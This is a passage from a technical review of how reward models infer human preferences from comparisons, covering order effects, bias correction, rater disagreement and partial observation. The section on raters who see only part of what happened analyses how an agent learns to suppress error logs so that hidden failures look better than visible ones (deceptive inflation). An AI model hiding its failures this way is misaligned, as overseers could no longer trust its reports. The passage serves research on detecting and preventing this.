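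An analyst may exclude some choices from the evidence, but only for a reason beyond the choices themselves, such as the person's confusion. Someone who discounts hyperbolically, for instance, may choose one option a day ahead and another on the day. The choices alone don't show whether to trust the earlier one, because temptation was further away, or the later one, because the person could then appreciate the reward properly.

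Now suppose raters compare responses A and B in both orders.

| Type of rater | Share of raters | Choice with A first | Choice with B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 50% | A | A |
| Always picks B | 20% | B | B |
| Picks whichever comes first | 30% | A | B |

Half the raters reveal a preference for A and a fifth for B. The other 30 per cent change their choice with the order of A and B, so they could prefer either. The share preferring A is therefore between 50 and 80 per cent, and the width of this range equals the share of raters whose choice changes.

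Often each rater sees only one order, so the analyst observes only that 80 per cent choose A when it comes first and 50 per cent choose A when it comes second. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that the same range follows from four assumptions:

- The order doesn't change which response a rater really prefers.
- The order each rater sees is unrelated to how that rater would choose, which random assignment ensures.
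- A rater who would pick the same response in both orders prefers it.
- The order sways raters in one direction only, so nobody picks A just because it comes second.

Under these assumptions, anyone who picks the response shown second would pick it in either order. The 50 per cent who pick A when it is shown second therefore always pick A, and the 20 per cent who pick B when it is shown second always pick B. If every rater sees both orders, the analyst can count these groups directly and needs only the first and third assumptions, as long as seeing one order doesn't affect the answer to the other.

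Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to 30–100 per cent. For example, 30 per cent of raters might always pick A, 50 per cent might pick whichever comes first and 20 per cent whichever comes second. A then gets 30 + 50 = 80 per cent of the votes when shown first and 30 + 20 = 50 per cent when shown second, as before. If all the swayed raters prefer B, only 30 per cent of raters prefer A, even though A gets at least half the votes in either position.

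A single estimate requires a fifth assumption, that the swayed raters prefer A as often as the consistent ones do. Of every 100 raters, 70 are consistent and 50 of those prefer A, so the estimate is 50 / 70, or 71 per cent. The assumption fails if the same factor affects both a rater's preference and their attention. For example, if A's advantage is hard to spot, the raters who would prefer A after careful thought may be unusually likely to choose by presentation order instead.

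Randomising the order and pooling the answers gives 65 per cent, halfway between 50 and 80. This figure is also inside the range, but using it to estimate what raters prefer requires assuming that the swayed raters are evenly split.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a company pension. When new employees had to opt in, 49.1 per cent joined, and when the company enrolled them by default, 85.9 per cent stayed in. Under the first four assumptions, the share who preferred to join was between those figures. Adding the fifth assumption gave an estimate of 77.7 per cent. But groups of employees who were less affected by the default were also keener to join, which suggests the fifth assumption was wrong. Adjusting for income, age, sex and race lowered the estimate to 75.0 per cent, and a model in which people ignored the default only when enough was at stake gave 69.2 per cent.

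The bounds may be fairly narrow for human raters of language models. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10 per cent of its comparisons with the options swapped, and people gave the same verdict over 90 per cent of the time. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second response by 5.1 per cent, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

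AI judges seem less consistent. The judges tested for *PRIMEAPE* (2026) saw each pair in both orders. They chose whichever option came first both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2 per cent. If people behaved similarly, the fourth assumption would be false.

Wording may matter more than order. In a survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), rephrasing two prompts without changing their meaning shifted average harm ratings by 17.7 points out of 100. The survey had only 15 participants and the shift was significant for only one of the prompts, so the result does little more than justify a larger study.

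The third assumption causes the most trouble when differences are hidden. Swapping the order of the responses exposes only the errors that the order causes. A rater who overlooks the wrong dose may pick the fluent, dangerous response in both orders, and the analyst would count this as a genuine preference.

### Giving less weight to answers that look biased

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to correct biases that appear regardless of how a question is presented. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and a feminist. Most choose the second, though it can't be more probable than the first.

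In their method, a language model acts as a judge and gives each human answer a score D between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to reflect a bias. The reward model then uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate rationality parameter for each answer,

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

In the main test, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a score of 0.35 gives β = 0.82 and a score of 0.45 gives β = 0.18.

Horter and colleagues used questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias and simulated the human answers, with three biased answers for every correct one. Before training, a small language model gave the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.7 per cent, because the model learned to copy the biased majority. Training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6 per cent.

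When three biased answers oppose one correct answer, the fitted reward favours the correct response if the β on the correct answer is more than three times the β on the biased ones. In the example above, 0.82 is more than 4.5 times 0.18, so the judge's scores outweigh the three-to-one majority.

This isn't really a model of how attentive raters are. A rater's attention would be the same for both possible answers to a question, so a low β would apply to both, and the majority would still win. Horter and colleagues tried something close to this on a smaller dataset. Accuracy was 9.4 per cent when β depended only on the question, compared with 9.9 per cent for a fixed β and 54.6 per cent when β depended on the chosen response. When β depends on the answer, the formula's probabilities don't even sum to 1. If the correct response is better by 1, the values above imply a 69 per cent chance of choosing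 it and a 46 per cent chance of choosing the other.

The improvement depends on the judge correctly identifying mistakes, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. For biases where the judge identified the more biased response over 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four biases where it did so less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they ran in the wrong direction, and chose k and θ using questions with known answers.

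That is reasonable for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but much harder to justify for a choice between two essays, where the judge may just have different tastes from the rater. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. Their tests included no human raters.

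*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate the probability that each answer is the reverse of what the rater intended. It assumes that the intended answers follow Bradley-Terry, the formula that weak assumptions were meant to avoid. Some such assumption is necessary because the same answers are consistent with opposite intentions. If 60 per cent of raters choose A, perhaps 70 per cent intended to and a quarter of all answers were reversed, or perhaps 30 per cent intended to and three quarters were reversed.

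An analyst could use an AI judge more cautiously by dropping every question on which it flags the majority's answer, leaving those comparisons undecided. The judge would then have to flag the majority answers that are wrong, but if it also flagged some correct ones, the only effect would be a larger feasible set.

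## Raters who see only part of what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. The video was their only evidence, so even careful raters could make this mistake, whereas the raters in the previous section could have found the wrong dose by reading more carefully.

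Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such raters. Events s produce an observation o, such as a video or a log file. The rater has a belief B(s | o), the probability of each possible course of events given the observation, and compares the returns expected under those beliefs:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(Σ B(s | o) G(s) − Σ B(s | o′) G(s))),

where G(s) is the true return and each sum runs over all courses of events. If raters saw everything, this would be the Bradley-Terry model, in which comparisons determine returns up to a constant.

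### How a hidden failure can beat a visible one

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation doesn't show up in the log.

Installing the drivers is worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts another 1. Suppose that when the log has no message about CUDA, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers or to have hidden a failure.

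| What happened after the drivers | Message about CUDA | True return | Return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeded | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed visibly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed and the agent hid it | None | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | None | 1 | −2 |

The hidden failure is worse than the visible one, but with β = 1 the rater prefers the log of the hidden failure 88 per cent of the time. The sign condition from earlier sections holds for the returns the rater expects, but not for the true returns.

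Standard training treats the last column as the true return. If the installation succeeds half the time, normal logging has an average return of 3.5 in both columns. Suppressing errors has a true average of 3 but an apparent average of 4.5, so training favours it. Training stops favouring suppression only if the rater thinks a missing message means a hidden failure more than five times out of six.

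More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure expects a return of −4.4 from the log of that run. Installing CUDA with normal logging has an average return of −2.5, which seems better to the rater, so standard training favours trying the installation even though it will probably fail.

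When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, standard training won't teach the agent to stop, whatever fixed level of suspicion the rater has. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while an attempt with errors suppressed produces either the same log or a visible success.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly optimal one. The overestimation error is how much the rater's expected return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is how much the expected return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. Both errors are averaged over the events a policy produces.

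- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a larger overestimation error than the reference policy and looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification: the policy has a smaller underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true return.

Suppressing errors in the first case is deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the return by 3 in half of the attempts, so the average error is 1.5, compared with 0 for normal logging. The futile attempt in the second case is overjustification. It removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan.

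They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the same events always produce the same observation, the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best. The reason is that

apparent return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error.

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the policy that looks best raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the left side grows. Then either overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

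Deceptive inflation is defined only in terms of returns and beliefs, so it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Neither failure would occur if the rater knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly about it. If the agent had been trained to suppress errors, such a rater would know from a missing success message that it had failed.

Lang and Forré cite some evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues. In that study, language models misled people with limited time or competence into overrating the models' performance on answers and computer programs. This resembles deceptive inflation, but limited time and competence are different from a blocked view, so the study supports the model only indirectly.

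### What the rater's beliefs average away

Standard training wrongly assumes that raters see everything, and this misspecification is part of the problem. Suppose instead that the analyst knows each rater's beliefs exactly. Take three of the courses of events above, which produce two different logs. The belief matrix B has a row for each log and a column for each course of events.

| Log | Visible failure | Agent stopped | Hidden failure |
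|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No message about CUDA | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying B by the list of true returns, (−4, 1, −5), gives the expected returns, (−4, −2). The raters' answers depend on the true returns only through these two numbers.

The null space of B contains every change to the returns that B turns into zeros. The first row requires no change to the return for a visible failure. The second requires the other two changes to cancel. The null space therefore consists of all multiples of (0, 1, −1), and the returns

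(−4, 1 + k, −5 − k)

produce the same answers for every k. With k = −6, stopping is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth 1. A machine that chose between the two using these returns would hide a failure, with a regret of 6 under the true returns. But the answers are also compatible with true returns of 299 for stopping and −303 for a hidden failure, in which case the regret would be 602. Since k can be any number, the answers put no limit on the regret.

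In general, the choice formula lets us recover the differences between expected returns from comparisons, so two return functions G and G̃ predict the same comparisons exactly when BG̃ = BG + c for some constant c. Each row of B sums to 1, so B leaves constants unchanged and B(G̃ − G − c) = 0. The ambiguity is therefore the null space of B, plus a harmless constant. If returns must be sums of rewards for individual states, the ambiguity includes only changes that such rewards can produce. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

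A weak assumption can sometimes settle the decision anyway. If the analyst makes the normative assumption that hiding a failure is never better than revealing it, then −5 − k is at most −4, so k is at least −1 and stopping is worth at least 0. Stopping is then better than either failure, although its exact value is unknown.

A noisy view of events can harm reward inference less than a blocked view. Suppose two events are worth 10 and 0, and a rater who sees signs of one is 90 per cent sure that it happened rather than the other. The rater then expects a return of 9 after signs of the first event and 1 after signs of the second. An analyst who knows these beliefs can divide the difference of 8 by 0.8 (0.9 minus 0.1) and recover the true difference of 10.

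### When modelling beliefs is enough

If several courses of events always produce the same observation, B has more columns than rows, so its null space contains nonzero vectors. The analyst can then recover the returns only if something else connects them.

Lang and colleagues' second example has such a connection. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. Suppose Python is worth 1, NumPy adds 5 and a failed attempt subtracts 1. A rater who thinks the two explanations equally likely expects a return of 3.5 from the ambiguous log.

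1. A failed attempt to install NumPy without Python is visible, and comparing it with doing nothing gives the cost of failure, 1.
2. Installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy is worth 0, so Python alone must be worth 1.
3. The ambiguous log is worth 3.5, which is halfway between 1 and the value of a silent success, so a silent success is worth 6.

This works because the return is a sum of separate rewards, so a failed attempt lowers it by the same amount with or without Python. If raters minded the failure more once Python was working, the calculation would be wrong.

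The CUDA task has no similar solution. The log contains the same success message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the rater's answers no better than 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed. Optimising the second pair of rewards would again favour suppressing errors, even though the analyst's model of the rater's beliefs was exactly right.

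Lang and colleagues compared standard training with training that used the correct belief matrix. They simulated the rater and supplied the exact probability of each answer.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief when the log has no message | Standard training | Training with known beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Normal logging |
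| CUDA, 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Normal logging | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Stop | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Detailed logging | Default logging | Default logging |

Knowing the beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, but Lang and colleagues attribute the second to luck, because the returns were still ambiguous. They also construct a case in which some returns that fit the answers lead to policies even worse than those from standard training. The experiment confirms that the calculations work in tiny environments, but it doesn't show that anyone could write down a real person's beliefs.

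### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

Lang and colleagues prove that the assumed beliefs needn't be perfect if the correct belief matrix leaves no ambiguity. For sufficiently small errors,

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q,

where G̃ is the inferred return function, ρ limits the size of the error in the belief matrix, and Q depends on the correct matrix. Halving the limit on the error in the beliefs halves the limit on the error in the returns. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's expected return.

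But Q can be very large when the matrix is close to leaving an ambiguity. In the NumPy example, suppose the rater gives a silent success a probability of 0.5 and the analyst assumes 0.45. The analyst then infers that a silent success has a return of 1 + 2.5 / 0.45 = 6.56 instead of 6. If the true probability is 0.10 and the analyst assumes 0.05, the rater values the ambiguous log at 1.5 and the inferred return is 1 + 0.5 / 0.05 = 11. The same 0.05 error nearly doubles the estimate because the rater's view of the log depends little on the value of a silent success.

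### Belief models that need not be exact

Lang and Forré assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw, because people don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength times its reward. The rater's score uses the same rewards but replaces the actual strengths with those the rater believes are present. For simplicity, Lang and Forré mostly assume that the analyst sees these scores directly.

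If the analyst knows the features and the rater's beliefs about them, a rater can be wrong about some cases without spoiling the inference. Suppose a rater misses the security flaw in a valid program and scores it 1, but notices a security flaw in another valid program that is otherwise the same and scores it −4. An analyst who knows which flaw the rater missed can infer that the flaw has a reward of −5, so the first program is also worth −4. If the rater missed such flaws in every program, any reward for security flaws would fit their scores.

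In general, the scores determine the return if every possible combination of true features is a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of combinations that the rater believed they saw. If the scores leave part of the return undetermined, prior knowledge about the rewards can determine some of it.

Lang and Forré then relax the requirement that the analyst know the rater's own features. They require instead that the analyst's model *cover* the true one, meaning that for every reward the rater might have, some reward in the analyst's model reproduces both the true returns and the rater's scores. For example, a reader may care how scary a story is, while the analyst's model includes only darkness and blood. If scariness always equals darkness plus twice the amount of blood, both in the stories and in the reader's beliefs about them, the analyst's model covers the reader's, even if the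 analyst doesn't know this formula.

A covering model can still be ambiguous, and it has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. If it has none, any reward in it that fits all the scores gives the correct return for every course of events. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the rater's model, but it also has more rewards to determine. In one example, a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid and the rater sees the grid only from below. A model that allows different rewards for mirror-image positions leaves some of those rewards undetermined. Requiring mirror images to have the same reward removes the ambiguity, provided the rater is indifferent between them.

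The covering condition still has to hold exactly, and Lang and Forré leave approximate covering to future work. They suggest using a capable language model's internal representations as the features. Other research has found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in such representations. Developers would fit a reward function to representations of what the rater believed, then apply it to representations of the full record.

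When the rater only lacks information, Lang and Forré could give the model just what the rater saw. When the rater also misunderstands what is visible, the model has to misunderstand it in the same way, so they propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or using a less capable version from earlier in training. They ran no experiments and call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model could write what a mistaken rater would write while its internal representations still encoded the flaw the rater missed.

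## Raters who disagree with one another

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, all raters share one reward function, A's reward is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and the raters who chose B made a mistake. But perhaps nobody made a mistake, and 60 per cent of people firmly prefer A while 40 per cent firmly prefer B. A developer should give everyone A in the first case, but doing so in the second gives 40 per cent of people the response they like less.

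### Noise or disagreement

If each rater answers once, anonymously, even unlimited data can reveal only the 60 per cent figure for this pair. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what could produce such a figure. They include a third explanation, that some raters have no preference and answer at random because the form makes them choose.

Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, so the average vote is 0.2. Let α be the share of answers that hide a tie or a wish to abstain. Let τ measure lasting disagreement, defined as the variance between raters in their own average vote. Every combination that satisfies

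α ≤ 1 − 0.2 and τ ≤ 1 − α − 0.2²

is compatible with the 60 per cent. Here are three of them.

| Explanation | τ | α | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 0.96 | 0 | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% toss a coin | 0.16 | 0.8 | 48% | 40% |

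The difference between the last two columns is always τ / 2, so the analyst can measure lasting disagreement by asking the same people again. Letting raters abstain allows the analyst to measure α. The analyst needs both measurements to describe the disagreement fully.

Repeating a question can make noise look like conviction. The calculation assumes that a rater's second answer depends only on the rater's views, but a rater who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it. Lasting disagreement also needn't come from different values, since a rater who overlooks a wrong dose once may overlook it again. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they tested their method only on synthetic data built to match the theory.

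### Hidden types of rater

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, imagine a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite rewards to the other half. For everyone who picks A with probability σ(z), somebody else picks it with probability σ(−z), so every pair splits 50–50. A population with no preferences would give the same results. If each person gives only one answer, we can't distinguish these populations, however many pairs we ask about.

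A choice among three options can distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are indifferent. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half the people and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half, and people follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. When they pick a favourite from all three, only 12 per cent pick B, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 paper by Fox and colleagues. One choice per person, from three or more options, determines the whole distribution of tastes in an infinite population if:

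- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the Boltzmann formula
- the features of the options vary continuously in every direction around zero
- people's weights are unrelated to the options they see
- very large weights are rare enough.

A full ranking of three options also works, because it includes the favourite.

The result depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula, which fixes the shape of the noise, so any remaining variation must come from differences in taste. The result also doesn't show that each person's tastes are stable, because data with one answer per person would look the same if people drew new weights before every question.

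Many pairwise answers from each person would also be enough to infer that person's weights, but each person would have to compare at least as many different pairs as there are features. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical because realistic reward models have so many features.

Their own experiment used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user made one choice. The algorithm alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. For the two opposed personalities, the best of these models favoured the preferred phrase 58 per cent of the time after training on choices among three options, compared with 52 and 55 per cent after training on pairs. Models trained with the true types reached 76 and 77 per cent, so adding a third option helped, but most of the gap remained.

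### What a pooled fit computes

Developers usually fit one Bradley-Terry reward to all raters' answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the alternatives. They assume that raters see every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each option any score.

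The proof comes from the condition for the best fit. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(A) to zero gives

Σ P(A, B) = Σ σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where both sums run over the alternatives B. Each option's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins. Since a higher reward always means more predicted wins, the rewards and the win rates have the same order. (The theorem adds a penalty on large rewards, which doesn't affect the order.)

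This literature calls one person's reward *utility*, so the average over people is average utility. In the example below, raters make no mistakes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Fitted Bradley-Terry reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A has by far the highest average utility and wins a majority against each alternative, but the fit puts B first. This is because all raters prefer B to C, whereas only 60% prefer A to C. If the developer had left out C, which nobody ranks first, the fit would have put A first.

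Raters can exploit this. If the 60 per cent pretended to like B least, B's average win rate would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count has long been known to reward such misreporting.

They also identify a case in which the pooled fit correctly ranks options by average utility. This happens when people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions describe idiosyncratic taste fairly well, but they fail when disagreement is concentrated on particular options, as it is on A here.

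Pooling can cause trouble even when raters share the same values, if they judge by different criteria. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. The model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher for 4 per cent of the prompts, compared with 52 per cent for the model trained on the helpfulness half and 25 per cent for the model trained on everything.

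They then trained models that give each response a distribution of scores. In one version, the response accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone. So the method detected that something was missing without data on what it was. However, it assumed a shape for the distributions that pairwise answers alone can't confirm.

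### How far a majority can be from the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money. The comparisons it learns from don't record how much each student cares. The researchers prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average utility.

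Even when raters disagree, their answers can limit the average difference between their utilities for A and B. Suppose answers are noiseless and each person's utility for A minus their utility for B lies between −1 and 1. If 60 per cent prefer A, the average difference is lowest when those people barely care and the other 40 per cent care as much as possible, which gives 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.4. The opposite case gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the average difference can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.6.

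This is Manski's missing-data calculation from the first section, with strength of preference as the missing answer. For any majority p, the range runs from −(1 − p) to p. Its width is always 1, and even a 99 per cent majority doesn't prove that A is better on average.

Several further assumptions would narrow the range:

- If everyone's difference is at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, the average lies between −0.1 and 0.4.
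- If a separate survey shows that people who prefer B do so by 0.3 on average, it lies between −0.12 and 0.48.
- If those who prefer B care at most 1.5 times as much, on average, as those who prefer A, the average can't be negative. In general, the limit is the odds of the majority, here 0.6 / 0.4.

The last assumption seems the most useful, because it replaces an unanswerable question about utilities with one that people can discuss. A ratio above 1.5 seems unlikely for a choice between two writing styles but is almost certain for the Pell Grant.

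Allowing for mistakes widens the range to between −0.8 and 1, if we assume only that each rater picks the option that is better for them at least half the time. The average difference is −0.8 if 20 per cent of raters slightly prefer A and always say so, while the other 80 per cent strongly prefer B but answer at random, which still gives A 60 per cent of the choices. The average difference is 1 if everyone strongly prefers A but picks it only 60 per cent of the time.

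If each rater instead follows Bradley-Terry with β = 1, the same 60 per cent puts the average between 0.40 and 0.44, a range that is narrow almost entirely because of the formula. Under that assumption, even the strongest supporter of A picks it only 73 per cent of the time, so there can't be groups of raters who firmly disagree with each other.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single policy serving different types of people should maximise their average reward, which can't be inferred from anonymous comparisons. It finds that even minimal information about the raters helps, and that full feedback from each type is enough to learn the best policy.

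### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the order of average utilities from anonymous answers by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The standard Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of the predicted difference in reward. Their loss is −1 if the option the rater chose has the higher predicted reward and 1 if it doesn't, so training maximises the number of correct predictions. This is the maximum score method from an earlier section, applied to differences between people as well as to noise.

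The motivation is that the standard loss gives decisive people too little influence. When reward is a weighted sum of features and the feature differences are normally distributed, minimising this loss recovers an average of people's feature weights in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of their answers. If one person's utilities for a pair of options differ by 5 and another's differ by 1, the first person's answers on that pair have about a thirtieth of the variance of the second's.

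The sign estimator assumes that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model and that tastes are symmetric around the average, so every departure from the average utilities is as common as the equal and opposite one. If A and B have the same average utility, the departures cancel and the vote splits 50–50. Raising A's average utility raises its share of the vote, so the majority in every pair favours the option with the higher average.

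With unlimited data, the estimator therefore correctly ranks every pair that raters see. If the reward is a weighted sum of features that vary continuously around zero, the estimator also recovers the direction of the average weights, though it converges slowly, as is typical of maximum score estimation.

Economists often assume symmetry by modelling tastes with a normal distribution. But symmetry rules out the firm 60–40 split that opened this section. If 60 per cent of raters have a difference of 1 and 40 per cent have a difference of −1, the average is 0.2, and the departures from it, 0.8 and −1.2, aren't symmetric. The majority still prefers the option with the higher average reward in this case, because both groups care equally.

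Most answers can favour an option that makes people worse off on average. In an example that Aouad and colleagues use against the standard loss, 70 per cent of people gain 1 from an option and the rest lose 10. The average is −2.3, yet 51 per cent of the answers favour the option. The sign estimator would favour it too. The estimator's advantage over the standard loss lies in combining many pairs. In the table above, for instance, it would put A first because a majority prefers A in both of its comparisons.

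Aouad and colleagues experimented with 200 "digital twins", descriptions of real Americans based on interviews of about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to another in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin, treated the fitted functions as the truth and drew simulated votes from them.

With 200,000 votes, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for the standard loss and 41° for the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 12 or 13 per cent to about 8 per cent. The sign estimator also beat a method that used raters' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. These results are encouraging because nobody imposed symmetry on the twins' preferences. However, one language model produced all those preferences, and real people may disagree more sharply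 or less evenly.

### The worst-case loss of welfare

Symmetry may fail, so it helps to know how bad the result could be. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that each person's choices follow a separate Bradley-Terry model.

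As a noiseless example, suppose everyone divides one point of utility between A and B, and 60 per cent prefer A. In the worst case, A's supporters split their point almost evenly and B's supporters give B everything. A's average utility is then about 0.3 and B's about 0.7, so choosing A gives a ratio of about 2.33. With a bare majority for A, the ratio approaches 3.

According to Aouad and colleagues, Gölz and colleagues show that recovering average utility is impossible in general, and the best known methods keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor. This guarantee doesn't need symmetry, but it is much weaker than getting the order right. A factor of two, for instance, would allow a method to lose half the achievable utility.

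The ratio also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. Adding one point to every utility in the example changes no one's choices but lowers the ratio from 2.33 to 1.7 / 1.3 = 1.31. It doesn't change the differences in average utility.

### Raters of unequal reliability

Now suppose that raters do share a reward function but some are more careful than others. The natural extension of Bradley-Terry gives each rater j a separate reliability βⱼ:

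P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(βⱼ(r(A) − r(B))).

An analyst can estimate the rewards and the raters' reliabilities together by fitting each in turn while holding the other fixed, until neither changes. Rater j gets a high reliability, βⱼ, for agreeing with the other raters where the difference in fitted rewards is large.

Suppose Alice picks A 88 per cent of the time and Ben picks it 62 per cent of the time. Their log-odds are 2 and 0.5, so Alice is four times as reliable. As with a single unknown β, multiplying every reward by a positive number and dividing every βⱼ by the same number doesn't change the answers. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average reliability to 1.

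Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability doesn't change the answers either. To rule out the reversed version, the analyst must assume that raters are, on the whole, better than chance. This is again the assumption that people don't systematically work against their own goals.

Differences in reliability between raters can't reverse a majority if every rater's reliability βⱼ is positive. They can distort the estimated sizes of reward differences, for example if careful raters judge the code and careless ones judge the poems. Like uneven attention, they can also give the pooled log-odds around a cycle of options a nonzero sum. No single Bradley-Terry reward then fits exactly, even though the majorities still form a consistent ranking. Modelling each rater's reliability corrects these problems and makes better use of the data.

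The model can treat dissent as carelessness. Suppose raters form two fixed groups, of 60 and 40 per cent, that firmly disagree on every question. If the analyst requires reliabilities to be at least zero, the best fit gives everyone in the minority a reliability of zero, so their votes have no effect. If negative values are allowed, each minority vote for B counts as evidence for A. Checking raters on questions with known answers helps to identify the careless ones, but it works only where there is a right answer.

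### What people want and how to weigh them

When raters have different reward functions, even the convention for setting the scale becomes an ethical choice. Rater j's answers depend only on the product βⱼuⱼ, where uⱼ is that rater's utility function. A firm answer may therefore come from someone who cares a lot or from someone who reads carefully, and we can't tell which from comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues assume the same amount of noise in everyone's utility, so they treat a person who answers more consistently as caring more. They justify maximising average utility with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of people's utilities from assumptions about rational choice but does not determine the weights.

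In the earlier table, multiplying the minority's utilities by 10 changes none of their answers, but it raises B's average utility to 8.6 while A's stays at 6. Whether A or B is better for the group depends on how one person's utility compares with another's, and people's choices don't determine that comparison.

Some results in this section don't involve comparing one person's utility with another's. Whether disagreement lasts, what distribution of tastes explains a set of choices and how a pooled fit ranks the options are questions about behaviour or mathematics. The bounds on average utility, the sign estimator's guarantee and the distortion ratio matter only to someone who wants to maximise average utility and accepts a common scale for everyone's utility.

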